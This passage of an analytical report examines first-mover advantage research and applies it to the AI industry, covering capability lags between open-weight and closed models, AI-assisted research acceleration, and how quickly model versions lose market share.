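Golder and Tellis studied 50 product categories and identified the pioneer confidently enough to calculate results for 36. They compared these pioneers with "early leaders", the firms with the largest market share when sales of the product began to grow.

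| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Led the market at the time of the study | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or five years in categories that began after the Second World War. Surviving pioneers had an average market share of 19%, so leaving out failed pioneers accounts for about half of the difference between the surveys' 30% and the 10% in the table. Golder and Tellis attribute the rest mostly to surveys that mistook successful followers for pioneers.

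Golder and Tellis chose categories that, if anything, favored pioneers. One group was products with a famous supposed pioneer, such as Xerox or Polaroid. Another came from a list of 25 brands that led their markets in 1923, of which 19 still led in 1983. People had cited that list as proof that pioneers last. Golder and Tellis traced 12 of the brands and found that only Crisco, a vegetable shortening, had been first. A lead can evidently last sixty years, but the firm that holds it seldom started the market.

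This evidence doesn't fully support either side of the argument about AI. A firm can miss the start of a market and still win it, but the firm that leads once sales take off may be very hard to displace.

The table also makes following look safer than it was. Early leaders are by definition firms that succeeded, whereas the pioneers include firms that failed. Pampers overtook the first disposable diaper, but the study leaves out the other followers that failed. The study therefore refutes the idea that going first secures a market, but it does not show that a typical follower does better. A 1995 review by Kalyanaram and colleagues, *Order of Market Entry*, tentatively concluded that order of entry is unrelated to long-term survival.

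The same review found that among packaged consumer goods and anti-ulcer drugs, a later entrant's market share was roughly the first entrant's share divided by the square root of the later entrant's position in the order of entry. By that rule, the second firm gets about 71% as much as the first, and the fourth gets half as much. This pattern is compatible with a high failure rate among pioneers if it mainly describes the brands that survived.

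Results also depend on how broadly a researcher defines the market. Golder and Tellis count Xerox as a follower because other companies already sold copying machines. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox was the first to sell a plain-paper copier. Google is similarly hard to classify because it was early to develop the technology behind chatbots but late to release one.

A large market share need not mean a large profit. Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon reviewed 66 tests of first-mover advantage in 1997, and 54 of them supported it (Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas, 2016, *The Role of Industry Dynamics in the Persistence of First Mover Advantages*). But VanderWerf and Mahon found no evidence of an advantage once they excluded market share as a measure and avoided several other questionable methods, according to UCLA Anderson Review. William Boulding and Markus Christen studied PIMS businesses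 and found that pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable afterward. A startup's investors might be very happy with that outcome, even if an incumbent eventually took the market.

### Rivals now arrive sooner

Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured how long a firm with a new product had the market to itself. Across 46 major innovations, the average time before competitors began to enter fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. Each period's average comes from a small number of products, but the change is too large to dismiss.

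A pioneer should gain a smaller advantage if rivals arrive sooner. Huff and Robinson (1994), in *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry*, examined 34 categories of frequently purchased consumer goods and found that surviving pioneers had a larger market-share advantage the longer they had gone without a rival. Competition then reduced that advantage, but second entrants needed more than two decades to eliminate it.

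Agarwal and Gort measured when the earliest competitors arrived, not how late a firm could enter and still do well. Pioneers no longer get 33 years to entrench themselves, but that doesn't mean incumbents can relax. An incumbent that took ten years to respond might once have been the second firm in the market, but today it might be the twentieth, entering after nineteen others had already been competing for the same customers.

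### The entry window in hard disk drives

In *Strategies for Survival in Fast-Changing Industries*, Christensen, Suarez and Utterback (1996) asked when it becomes too late to enter an industry. They studied makers of hard disk drives from 1975 to 1990, using a trade publication that tracked every company worldwide that had announced a drive. Including companies that never shipped one largely removed survivor bias. Of the 124 firms that entered after 1976, 100 failed.

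The turning point was the arrival of a dominant design, an arrangement of parts that all the surviving manufacturers came to use. IBM sold the first hard drive in 1956, but the standard version, which sealed the disks in a dust-free case and included its own control electronics, took about thirty years to develop. IBM, Shugart, Seagate and Quantum each contributed a major element, but in 1983 Maxtor, which had just entered the industry, became the first to announce a drive that combined them all.

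Christensen and colleagues estimated each firm's chance of leaving the industry in a given year, accounting for its size, its technology and the market it had entered. Firms that entered between 1980 and 1983, just before the standard design took hold, were less likely to fail than those that entered earlier or later. A small firm that had made poor choices in every other respect had a 67% chance of leaving in its fifth year if it had entered in that period and an 85% chance if it had not. Those figures imply that entering in that period cut the odds of failure by about 64%, but the coefficient in the paper's table implies 78%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. A firm's exact place in the order of entry did not help to predict survival once the model included the other factors.

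Christensen and colleagues attribute the window to what firms had to learn. Early entrants had learned to make many different models in small numbers, which became a handicap when customers wanted millions of similar drives. Late entrants faced competitors that already knew how to develop products quickly and make them in volume. They also had few protected niches in which to learn. Annual sales rose from under 2 million drives in 1984 to over 25 million in 1990, and the time to design a new model fell from about 30 months to 12.

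A firm's choice of market also mattered. In an earlier study of the same industry, Christensen estimated a 65% chance of success for firms that took proven technology into a new market and 38% for firms that took new technology into a new market. He put the chance at 11% for firms that entered an established market, regardless of their technology.

The window for entry just before a standard design emerges is easier to identify in retrospect than at the time. The researchers already knew when the standard design had emerged when they tested whether entering just ahead of it helped. The personal computer also took off in those years, which would have helped any firm selling small drives. *Perfect timing?* (Suarez, Grodal and Gotsopoulos, 2013) proposes that the window opens when a dominant category emerges, meaning that people agree on what kind of product they are looking at, and closes when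 a dominant design emerges. Managers might recognize the opening from the way customers and journalists talk, but the closing is harder to see because several designs may look promising until one of them wins.

### Established firms in medical imaging

Medical imaging is a better test than disk drives of whether an incumbent's existing assets protect it. Disk drives were a poor business for almost everyone, while a company that already sells X-ray machines can sell a new kind of scanner to the same hospitals.

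The best-known case is the CT scanner, which builds a cross-sectional picture of the body from X-rays. EMI, a British music and electronics company with little presence in medical imaging, introduced the first commercially viable scanner in 1972. General Electric entered later but overtook EMI in 1977, and EMI left the business in 1979 (Foss, 2007, *Why the Strong May Be Late*). General Electric apparently won because it had the sales force and service network that EMI lacked.

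Mitchell (1991), in *Dual clocks*, argues that studies of entry order go wrong when they rank all entrants in a single sequence. Suppose three startups launch a new scanner, followed by two established imaging companies. If the fourth entrant takes most of the market, late entry appears to have helped, though the company may have won because it entered before the other established one. Mitchell therefore measured order of entry among all entrants and, separately, among incumbents. He found a trade-off between market share and survival, so the entry date that gives a firm the best chance of a large share may not give it the best chance of surviving.

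Staying out of a new technology could also damage a firm's existing business. *Death of the Lethargic* followed 371 incumbents in four established kinds of medical imaging between 1953 and 1989, as five new kinds appeared. Incumbents that expanded into a new kind survived longer in their original business and held a larger share of it than the rest, even where demand for the old product continued. But by some measures, a failed expansion hurt the original business more than not expanding.

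Imaging firms that stayed out sometimes lost ground in the products they were protecting, which is a serious problem for the case for waiting. Part of the explanation may be that healthy companies were more likely to expand, in which case declining firms would have done poorly whatever they chose.

Bayus and Agarwal (2007) studied the personal computer industry from 1974 to 1994 and found that firms diversifying from other businesses initially survived better than startups. Among late entrants, however, the startups did better. Established firms' experience apparently helped them more when they entered early.

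### When technology and markets change quickly

In 2005 Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla argued that studies of first-mover advantage kept producing conflicting results because the advantage depends on how fast the technology improves and how fast the market grows. The table sets out their reasoning.

| | Slow-growing market | Fast-growing market |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow technical change** | The early firm can keep its customers and its technical lead. | The early firm's skills stay useful, but followers can find plenty of new customers. |
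| **Fast technical change** | Followers can offer something better, but must win customers away from the early firm. | Followers can offer something better to customers who have not yet chosen, so a lasting lead is least likely. |

Each kind of change weakens the mechanisms that Lieberman and Montgomery described. Fast technical change makes an early firm's knowledge and equipment obsolete, and fast market growth makes switching costs matter less. If a pioneer has locked in all one million customers in a market and the market then triples, the two million new customers are still free to choose a rival.

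Gomez and colleagues tested these predictions on 65 mobile phone operators in 19 European markets between 1998 and 2008, when operators moved from second-generation to third-generation networks. The switch reduced the pioneers' advantage in both profit and market share. Rapid market growth also reduced their advantage in market share, but the evidence for an effect on profit was less clear.

A strength of the mobile study is that researchers knew exactly when each operator had started. But the setting is rather protected, because governments license only a few operators in each country and a follower that already has a license can count on being allowed to compete. Lanzolla also helped design both the scheme and the test. Support from other researchers includes a study that found no first-mover advantage in security software, a turbulent industry, according to *Entry-timing strategies* (Fosfuri,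 Lanzolla and Suarez, 2013).

The scheme contradicts the claim that rapid progress leaves incumbents less time to wait. If fast improvement makes an early lead less durable, a firm gives up less by letting a rival take that lead. Tewari's AI waiting paradox supports the same conclusion.

The argument for entering quickly can hold despite this if it relies on customers' habits instead of a technical lead. Its proponents must show that these habits form quickly and last even when a rival has a better model.

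### Firms choose when to enter

All these studies compare firms that chose when to enter. If strong firms tend to enter early, early entry will look beneficial even when timing makes no difference.

Early entrants can survive more often than late ones even when entering early doesn't help them, if stronger firms tend to enter first. In a hypothetical industry, 50 strong firms each have a 60% chance of surviving whenever they enter, and 50 weak firms each have a 20% chance. If 40 of the strong firms and 10 of the weak ones enter early, and the rest enter late, then on average 26 of the 50 early firms survive (52%), compared with 14 of the 50 late firms (28%).

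When companies began making televisions in the United States, firms with experience in radio survived better than newcomers. Fosfuri and colleagues note that the larger and more experienced of these radio firms also entered earlier. When weaker firms enter first, pioneers can look worse than they should. In CT scanners, EMI entered before a stronger firm, so its failure may have had more to do with its own weaknesses than with going first.

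Success can also cause early entry. Samsung used the large profits from one generation of memory chips to be first with the next, according to Lieberman and Montgomery. Its record therefore does not show how an ordinary chipmaker would have done if it had entered as early.

Incumbents also copy one another. *Competitor See, Competitor Do* found that an established firm was more likely to enter a new niche after a rival of similar size and resources had done so. If several incumbents enter in the same year and prosper, they may have chosen a good moment, or they may have followed each other into a growing market. Igami dealt with this problem in a study of disk drives by modeling each firm's decision to enter instead of treating its entry date as random, but the results depend on the model being right.

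Researchers often try to correct for differences between firms by comparing those with similar prices, advertising and product quality. When William Robinson and Claes Fornell did this with consumer goods, the estimated effect of pioneering on market share fell to slightly below zero and was statistically insignificant. But this correction can understate the benefit of entering early, because a pioneer may have a better product as a result of having made it for longer.

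The ideal study would compare how a firm did after entering early with how the same firm would have done had it waited. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Richard Makadok and Kubilay Cirik proposed in 2023 that researchers estimate the second outcome, which can't be observed. Until researchers do this for many industries, the statistics are more useful for ruling out simple rules, such as "the first firm wins," than for estimating how much a particular company would lose by waiting a year.

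### What carries over to AI

Suarez and Lanzolla predict that an early entrant's lead is least durable when technology changes fast and the market grows fast, and AI meets both conditions. This is encouraging for a late incumbent, but the prediction assumes that early firms get stuck with old technology, which chatbot makers can avoid by upgrading. And when an early firm does lose its lead, another startup may take it instead of an incumbent.

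The disk-drive entry window is harder to apply to AI. It closed when the industry settled on one design, and it isn't clear what the equivalent would be. The chatbot looked like the standard product until developers began selling agents. A company deciding whether to enter today cannot tell whether it is in the position of a disk-drive maker in 1979, 1982 or 1986.

Mitchell's two clocks are more immediately useful, because an incumbent that measures its delay only against startups, and not against other established firms, may overlook the more dangerous rival. When Apple lets OpenAI go first, it gives a head start to a company that makes most of its money in other ways and has no comparable base of phones. Google is a more dangerous company to let go first because it also controls a phone operating system and can put an assistant on billions of devices.

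Evidence from past industries also gives little support for waiting with minimal investment. Golder and Tellis attribute early leaders' success to their willingness to commit large resources once they entered, often before the market had grown much. Lieberman similarly advises industry giants to be well-funded fast followers rather than late ones.

It is uncertain how long a firm can wait to enter frontier AI and still succeed. The early leaders in postwar product categories entered an average of five years after the pioneers. The same delay, counted from the release of ChatGPT, would give an AI follower until late 2027. This average is a limited guide to AI because it comes from markets for goods such as microwave ovens and light beer, and it excludes firms that waited just as long and lost.

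## How long a lead in AI capability lasts

In the model by Chu and colleagues, a late firm's market share depends on whether the early firm's head start in learning shrinks or persists. Researchers can check, at least roughly, whether a lead in AI is shrinking by giving different AI models the same tests. The usual measure is capability lag, which is how long ago the best model first reached a trailing model's current level. If a model released in September does about as well as the best model of the previous March, its lag is six months.

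Most published estimates compare open-weight models with closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. This comparison matters to late entrants because they can download the best open-weight model, so they need not be much further behind the leaders than that model is. It also shows how followers with fewer chips have fared. But these followers already have experience (Alibaba, for example, has released models since 2023), so a firm that trains its first model now should expect to take longer than they did.

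Many of the estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale. Each benchmark has an estimated difficulty, the ability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. The index assigns each model the ability that best fits all its scores, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

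### Looking back and looking forward

A backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. They differ when the two progress at different speeds:

forward lag = backward lag × (leader's speed / follower's speed).

A follower that is six months behind and progresses half as fast as the leader will need a year to match today's best model, and by then the leader will have a better one.

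Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives figures that fit this formula. It uses data from METR, which evaluates AI models, on the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a person would need. Open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind closed models. But the length of task they could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, so at that rate they would reach the closed models' current level in about 3.1 months.

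*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated that Kimi K3, a large open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind the leading American models. But it projected that Moonshot would take 8.6 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had unveiled in April, and that Chinese developers as a group would take 11 months. On Epoch's index, Chinese models were improving more slowly than American ones.

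Unlike the backward-looking lag, which is measured, the forward-looking lag is a forecast, and such forecasts have a mixed record. scaling01 expected Moonshot to match Mythos Preview in late December 2026, and almost certainly not before November 7. On November 4, Moonshot released the weights of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) rates level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch's index places Fable 5.1 above the estimated score of Mythos Preview, so Moonshot may have beaten the forecast. This evidence is indirect because Raschka used an index from another testing company, Artificial Analysis.

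Forecasts can also underestimate how long a lead will last. In June 2026, Dborin (2026, in *Prediction*) extended a trend line on Artificial Analysis's main index and projected that the lag of open-weight models would reach zero on December 3. Raschka, using a related index, measured the lag on that date at 93 days. Dborin had already warned against relying on this projection, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed almost flat, at just under five months.

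### How far behind open-weight models are

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was briefly level with the best closed model in 2024.

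Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the leading model by an average of four months from January to May. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the leader was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. This method favors the followers, because a model could count as having caught up while scoring slightly lower. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a gain that took OpenAI eight and a half months.

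A model's measured lag depends on the date of measurement, because it grows by a day each day until the follower releases something better. In Raschka's December figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on December 3. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier releases ranged from 71 days behind for Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

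These averages may make followers look closer to the leaders than they are, since a developer can train a model on the kinds of question that appear in public tests, or on the questions themselves. *How far behind are open models* therefore separated nine public benchmarks from eight private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot freely see. It measured the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold, usually set every five percentage points, and an open-weight model crossing the same one. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 followed 4.3 months later.

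By this method, open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and then grew on both sets of benchmarks. On Artificial Analysis's main index, by contrast, the lag shrank from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026, according to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*

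Two problems would make the lag look longer on private benchmarks than it is. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and faulty setups at those companies can lower the scores. OpenAI also had some access to FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks. Even so, a company that plans to rely on an open-weight model should probably give the private results more weight, because its own work resembles a test that the developer has not seen.

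The lag also depends on the skill. In mid-2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on hacking tasks and a simulated attack on a corporate network. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag at the upper end of that range for a newer model, GLM-5.3, on different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that open-weight models were also about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

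### How long one model stays in front

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capabilities index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026). Between February 2024 and that analysis, the lead changed 17 times and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

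A company can hold the lead longer than any one of its models, because the model that overtakes its best one may also be its own. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, led for seven weeks before OpenAI's GPT-5.5 overtook it. For a firm entering late, it is more useful to know how far each developer trails. The table calculates this for six models by finding the first model that scored at least as high, using scores Epoch AI published in May 2026.

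| Developer | Model | Released | Score | First model to score as high | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | 158.2 | itself | none |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 19, 2026 | 156.6 | itself | none |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16, 2026 | 156.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 weeks |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 8, 2026 | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 2 months |
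| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | April 20, 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5 months |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | April 7, 2026 | 149.9 | GPT-5 | 8 months |

A lag of several weeks in this table may just be noise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.7 runs from 153 to 164, which includes the scores of both leaders. GLM-5.1 scored 0.06 points below GPT-5. If it had scored slightly higher, it would have been matched to a later model and its lag would have been shorter.

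A developer's lag can also shrink suddenly. Meta's previous best model on the index, Llama 4 Maverick, matched the level the leaders had reached in September 2024, so the release of Muse Spark cut Meta's lag from about 19 months to two. Until then, anyone extrapolating Meta's position would have expected it to keep falling behind.

### Why followers catch up

A follower knows that what it is trying to build is possible, and often knows roughly how to build it. When OpenAI showed that a model could improve its answers by reasoning at length before replying, other developers no longer had to wonder whether the approach was worth the money. Published papers and released weights supply further details. According to Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, Kimi K3 came from scaling up known ingredients, such as data, algorithms and training environments, whereas DeepSeek-R1 came from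 a very quick switch to the new kind of reasoning model.

Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, including what their old laboratory tried without success. A follower that hires one of them can avoid months of failed experiments, but it may still lack the routines and software that let the old laboratory run experiments quickly.

The computation needed to reach a given level of capability also falls over time. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index in January 2026 than xAI's Grok 4 had six and a half months earlier. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 took about 86 times as much computation, but labels that figure speculative. Users also need less computing power over time. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year.

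A developer can also use distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. These may be the stronger model's own answers or its grades for the attempts of the model being trained. According to scaling01, Anthropic has repeatedly reported tracing such activity to Chinese laboratories, but outsiders do not know how much it helped. Distillation requires access to a stronger model, so it is better suited to closing a gap than to taking the lead. A leader can prevent rivals from distilling its best model by keeping that model private.

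Epoch AI has argued that a training run that starts later can overtake a longer one that started earlier. Suppose two companies spend the same amount each month. One begins a 24-month run today, using today's chips and methods throughout, and gets 1 unit of useful computation a month. The other waits a year, until the same money buys three times as much computation, and then trains for 12 months. Both finish on the same day, but the late company has used 36 units to the early company's 24 and spent half as much.

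If, for illustration, the computation that a given sum buys triples each year, the best training run lasts 1/ln 3 years, or about 11 months. A developer that can add new chips or methods partway through a run is less likely to be overtaken by a latecomer. The argument implies a limit on what a company can gain from one enormous early run, but it does not show that a latecomer overtakes a leader that starts a fresh run every few months.

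A company with many users can train its models on their reactions. This advantage is harder to copy than some, because a follower without users lacks that feedback even when the training methods are published. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could use such feedback to pull ahead.

### A crowded frontier

The top model's lead over other models has shrunk on LM Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the one they prefer. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) examined ratings of 422 models from 59 organizations. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the top model's lead over the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, its lead over the 20th by 61%, and its lead over the 50th by 66%.

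The number of separate developers within 100 rating points of the leader also rose by a factor of 2.4, which suggests that the crowding is not just the leading companies releasing many similar models. Under the standard rating formula, people prefer a model with a 100-point lead about 64% of the time, so a developer in this group would win more than a third of comparisons with the leader.

Raman and colleagues also found that developers tended to improve most in the categories, such as math, coding and creative writing, where they trailed the best rival by the most. A gap 10 points larger predicted 4.8 points more improvement in the developer's next release. The pattern held for 10 of 12 developers and was strongest among weaker models. It remained after a check for regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad score to improve the next time by chance.

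In the study's theory, developers catch up because of diminishing returns. A developer that is weak at math can still make easy improvements that the leader has already made. The models are still not interchangeable, since in 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was stronger or weaker than expected in every quarter. The study does not prove that competition caused the crowding, because competition and research advanced together.

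Ratings may also converge because people cannot tell two good answers apart. Two models might write equally pleasant emails while only one can run a week-long software project. That could explain why ratings grew closer while private benchmarks showed a growing lag.

When more companies offer models of nearly equal ability, a company that plans to rent a model benefits from having more suppliers to choose from, but one that plans to sell its own faces more competition.

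### The speed a follower needs

A follower that matches the leader's speed never catches up, even if it is making impressive progress. To draw level in *T* months, a follower that is *L* months behind needs a speed of

*a* + *L*/*T*,

where 1 is the leader's speed until now and *a* is its speed from now on.

Suppose a follower is nine months behind the leader and wants to catch up in 18 months. If the leader keeps its current pace, the follower must cover 27 months of the leader's progress in 18 months, which requires 1.5 times the leader's speed. If the leader doubles its pace, the follower must cover what would have taken the leader 45 months at its original speed, which requires 2.5 times that speed.

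If the leader doubles its pace while the follower only matches the leader's old speed, then after 18 months the follower will be where the leader was 13.5 months earlier. The follower will need another 27 months to reach the leader's level at month 18. The backward-looking lag of 13.5 months understates the problem because it measures how long the leader took to cover the gap, and the leader moves twice as fast as the follower.

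### Whether AI-assisted research is widening leads

The second case may already be happening. AI systems now write code and run experiments for the companies that build them, so a company with a better system might build the next one sooner. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's researchers were doubling their use of coding agents, valued at list prices, roughly every month by October 2026.

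*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of a speed-up. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the change to AI's help with research. Outsiders cannot examine much of the basis for these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

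In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR also analyzed OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. It found that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. This does not mean that the models' usefulness grew seven times as fast.

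Scores on Epoch's index also point to faster progress. The best score rose by about 9 points in the eight and a half months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, then by nearly 15 in less than seven months, reaching 174 with Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, November 11, 2026). That is about twice the earlier rate, but Epoch added benchmarks to the index in the meantime, so scores from different months are not perfectly comparable.

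In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its own progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organizational investment. By late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, was saying that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

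Faster research at the leading companies widens their leads only if followers speed up less. So far, the public record shows no clear widening of leads measured in time. By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind about three months later. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch's index, level with Claude Fable 5.1, and brought Google closer to the frontier than at any time since February. Google thus kept up with Anthropic's September model while seeing no speed-up from AI in its own research.

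But if the leaders have doubled their pace, a lag of 64 days now covers as much progress as 128 days did before. Fable 5.2 moved ahead of Gemini 4 Argon by 8 points within weeks, a gap equal to the average between the best closed and open-weight models earlier in the year. Followers can also pay to use the leaders' released models to speed up their own research. The leaders' remaining advantage comes from their unreleased models, and public benchmarks cannot measure it.

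### What benchmarks miss

Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company unveiled it. The public got Claude Fable 5, a model with a nearly identical estimated score, on June 9. Measuring a rival's lag from Fable 5's release could therefore understate it by three and a half months, because Anthropic may already have had an equally capable model in February. scaling01, who supplies the dates, cautions that the February version may have differed from the one Anthropic later described.

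The table of developers has the same distortion. It shows Anthropic eight weeks behind on April 16, nine days after the company unveiled a model that probably outscored everything in the table. Followers have unreleased models too, but a leading company has more reason to hold one back, whether for safety, to save computing power or to keep rivals from copying it.

A fixed set of tests also becomes less useful over time, because a test can't distinguish between good models once they all score near 100%, and the tests that replace it may reward different skills. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* therefore divides the history of AI models into eras and compares those in each era on the benchmarks that mattered at the time.

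Benchmarks often leave out cost, which can make a lag look shorter or longer than it is. scaling01 argues that Kimi K3 uses more reasoning than its American rivals to reach an answer, so its true lag is longer than its scores suggest. But when AISI compared prices, a full attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those are advertised prices, which may not cover what the companies spend, and DeepSeek's model did not get as far in the attack.

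For some work, a model from nine months ago is good enough. A programmer who commented on the 17-benchmark study had access to Claude Opus 4.6 but sometimes used a much smaller open-weight model from Alibaba. The smaller model did much of the boring work, and because it needed close supervision, the programmer still understood the code.

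## How fast AI models lose customers

A developer that catches up with the leaders within months gains little if customers have already settled on an older model. Sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, suggest that its customers, most of whom build software with the models, don't settle for long. OpenRouter offers models from nearly every major developer through a single connection, so customers can switch from one company's model to another's by changing one line of code. They pay by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes.

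*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reconstructs weekly sales on the marketplace from February 2024 to October 2026, mostly from archived copies of its web pages. It covers 358 model versions from 41 developers. A version is one set of trained parameters, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its abilities stay the same after release, so if it loses business at an unchanged price, buyers have probably found something better.

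The study counts a version as frontier if its capability at launch put it in the top tenth of versions then on sale. Buyers take a few weeks to adopt a new version, so Zhang and colleagues tracked each one's share of revenue from its fourth week. The median frontier version lost half of its share in the next 12 weeks and three quarters in 20, and had about 4% of it left after a year. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, rose to 18% of the marketplace's revenue but had less than 1% a year after its launch. Developers usually announce a version's retirement about 11 months after releasing it, and by then it has 2.5% of its peak share.

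A model version can lose nearly all its market share and still earn about as much money if the market grows fast enough. Suppose a version has 10% of a market worth $1 million a week, so it earns $100,000 a week. A year later, buyers spend $12 million a week and its share is 0.8%, so it earns $96,000. Something like this happened on OpenRouter, where spending grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year. Among versions still on sale at the end of that year, the median one was earning 8% less than in its fourth week.

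But OpenRouter's revenue grew unusually fast. If the market had grown only as fast as OpenAI's or Anthropic's total revenue, the median version's revenue would have fallen by between 67% and 78%. In either case, a company that watches only its own revenue could be slow to notice that it is losing the market.

### Who gains the lost share

Zhang and colleagues attribute about four fifths of a frontier version's first-year decline to newer versions from rival developers. The same developer's newer versions account for between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily buyers move from one of its models to the next. Price changes account for almost none of the decline. The first two estimates come from different calculations, so they need not add up to 100%.

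The study got these figures by assuming that versions at least 26 weeks old with unchanged prices stayed equally attractive. It therefore treated a fall in their combined share as an improvement in the rest of the market, and divided that improvement among the versions that had gained. The result is approximate because it rests on only 28 frontier versions. It also depends on which versions count as older, and the part attributed to rivals falls to 53% if the older versions must be at least a year old.

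Earlier work on the same marketplace seems to contradict this. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped sharply, but use of competing developers' models did not visibly change. Use of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly that month without an obvious drop in use of any comparable model. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found similar patterns in later launches. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* concludes from this research that new models rarely draw their demand from other developers' models.

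Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Fradkin counted the tokens each model handled in the weeks around a launch, whereas Zhang and colleagues looked at market shares over a year. Suppose an older model handles 100 of the market's 200 tokens, and a rival's launch brings in 200 more. The older model still handles 100 tokens, so a token count shows no loss, but its share has fallen from 50% to 25%, and a calculation based on shares attributes the whole decline to the rival.

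Some of the rival's gain came from work that new or existing customers had never done with the older version, so the four fifths is not the share of departing customers who went to a rival. Across 277 applications, a frontier version's share of the use within an app halved in about 12 weeks, and apps that relied on older versions grew slightly faster than the rest, so the decline does not come from older apps falling out of use.

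Launches also come too close together for anyone to isolate the effect of a single one. Zhang and colleagues found that the leading versions from four developers each faced between 48 and 74 releases of comparable or better rival models, more than one every two weeks.

Under either reading, a late entrant can win new customers while the market is growing, as Suarez and Lanzolla predicted. If growth slowed, the entrant would have to take customers from other developers, and the launches that Fradkin studied offer little evidence that this happens quickly.

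### Why the share of an unchanged model falls

Zhang and colleagues explain the decline with a standard economic model of how buyers choose among competing products. Let *k*ᵢ be the capability of version *i*, and let θ be buyers' sensitivity to capability. If all versions have the same price and other features, the share of version *i* is

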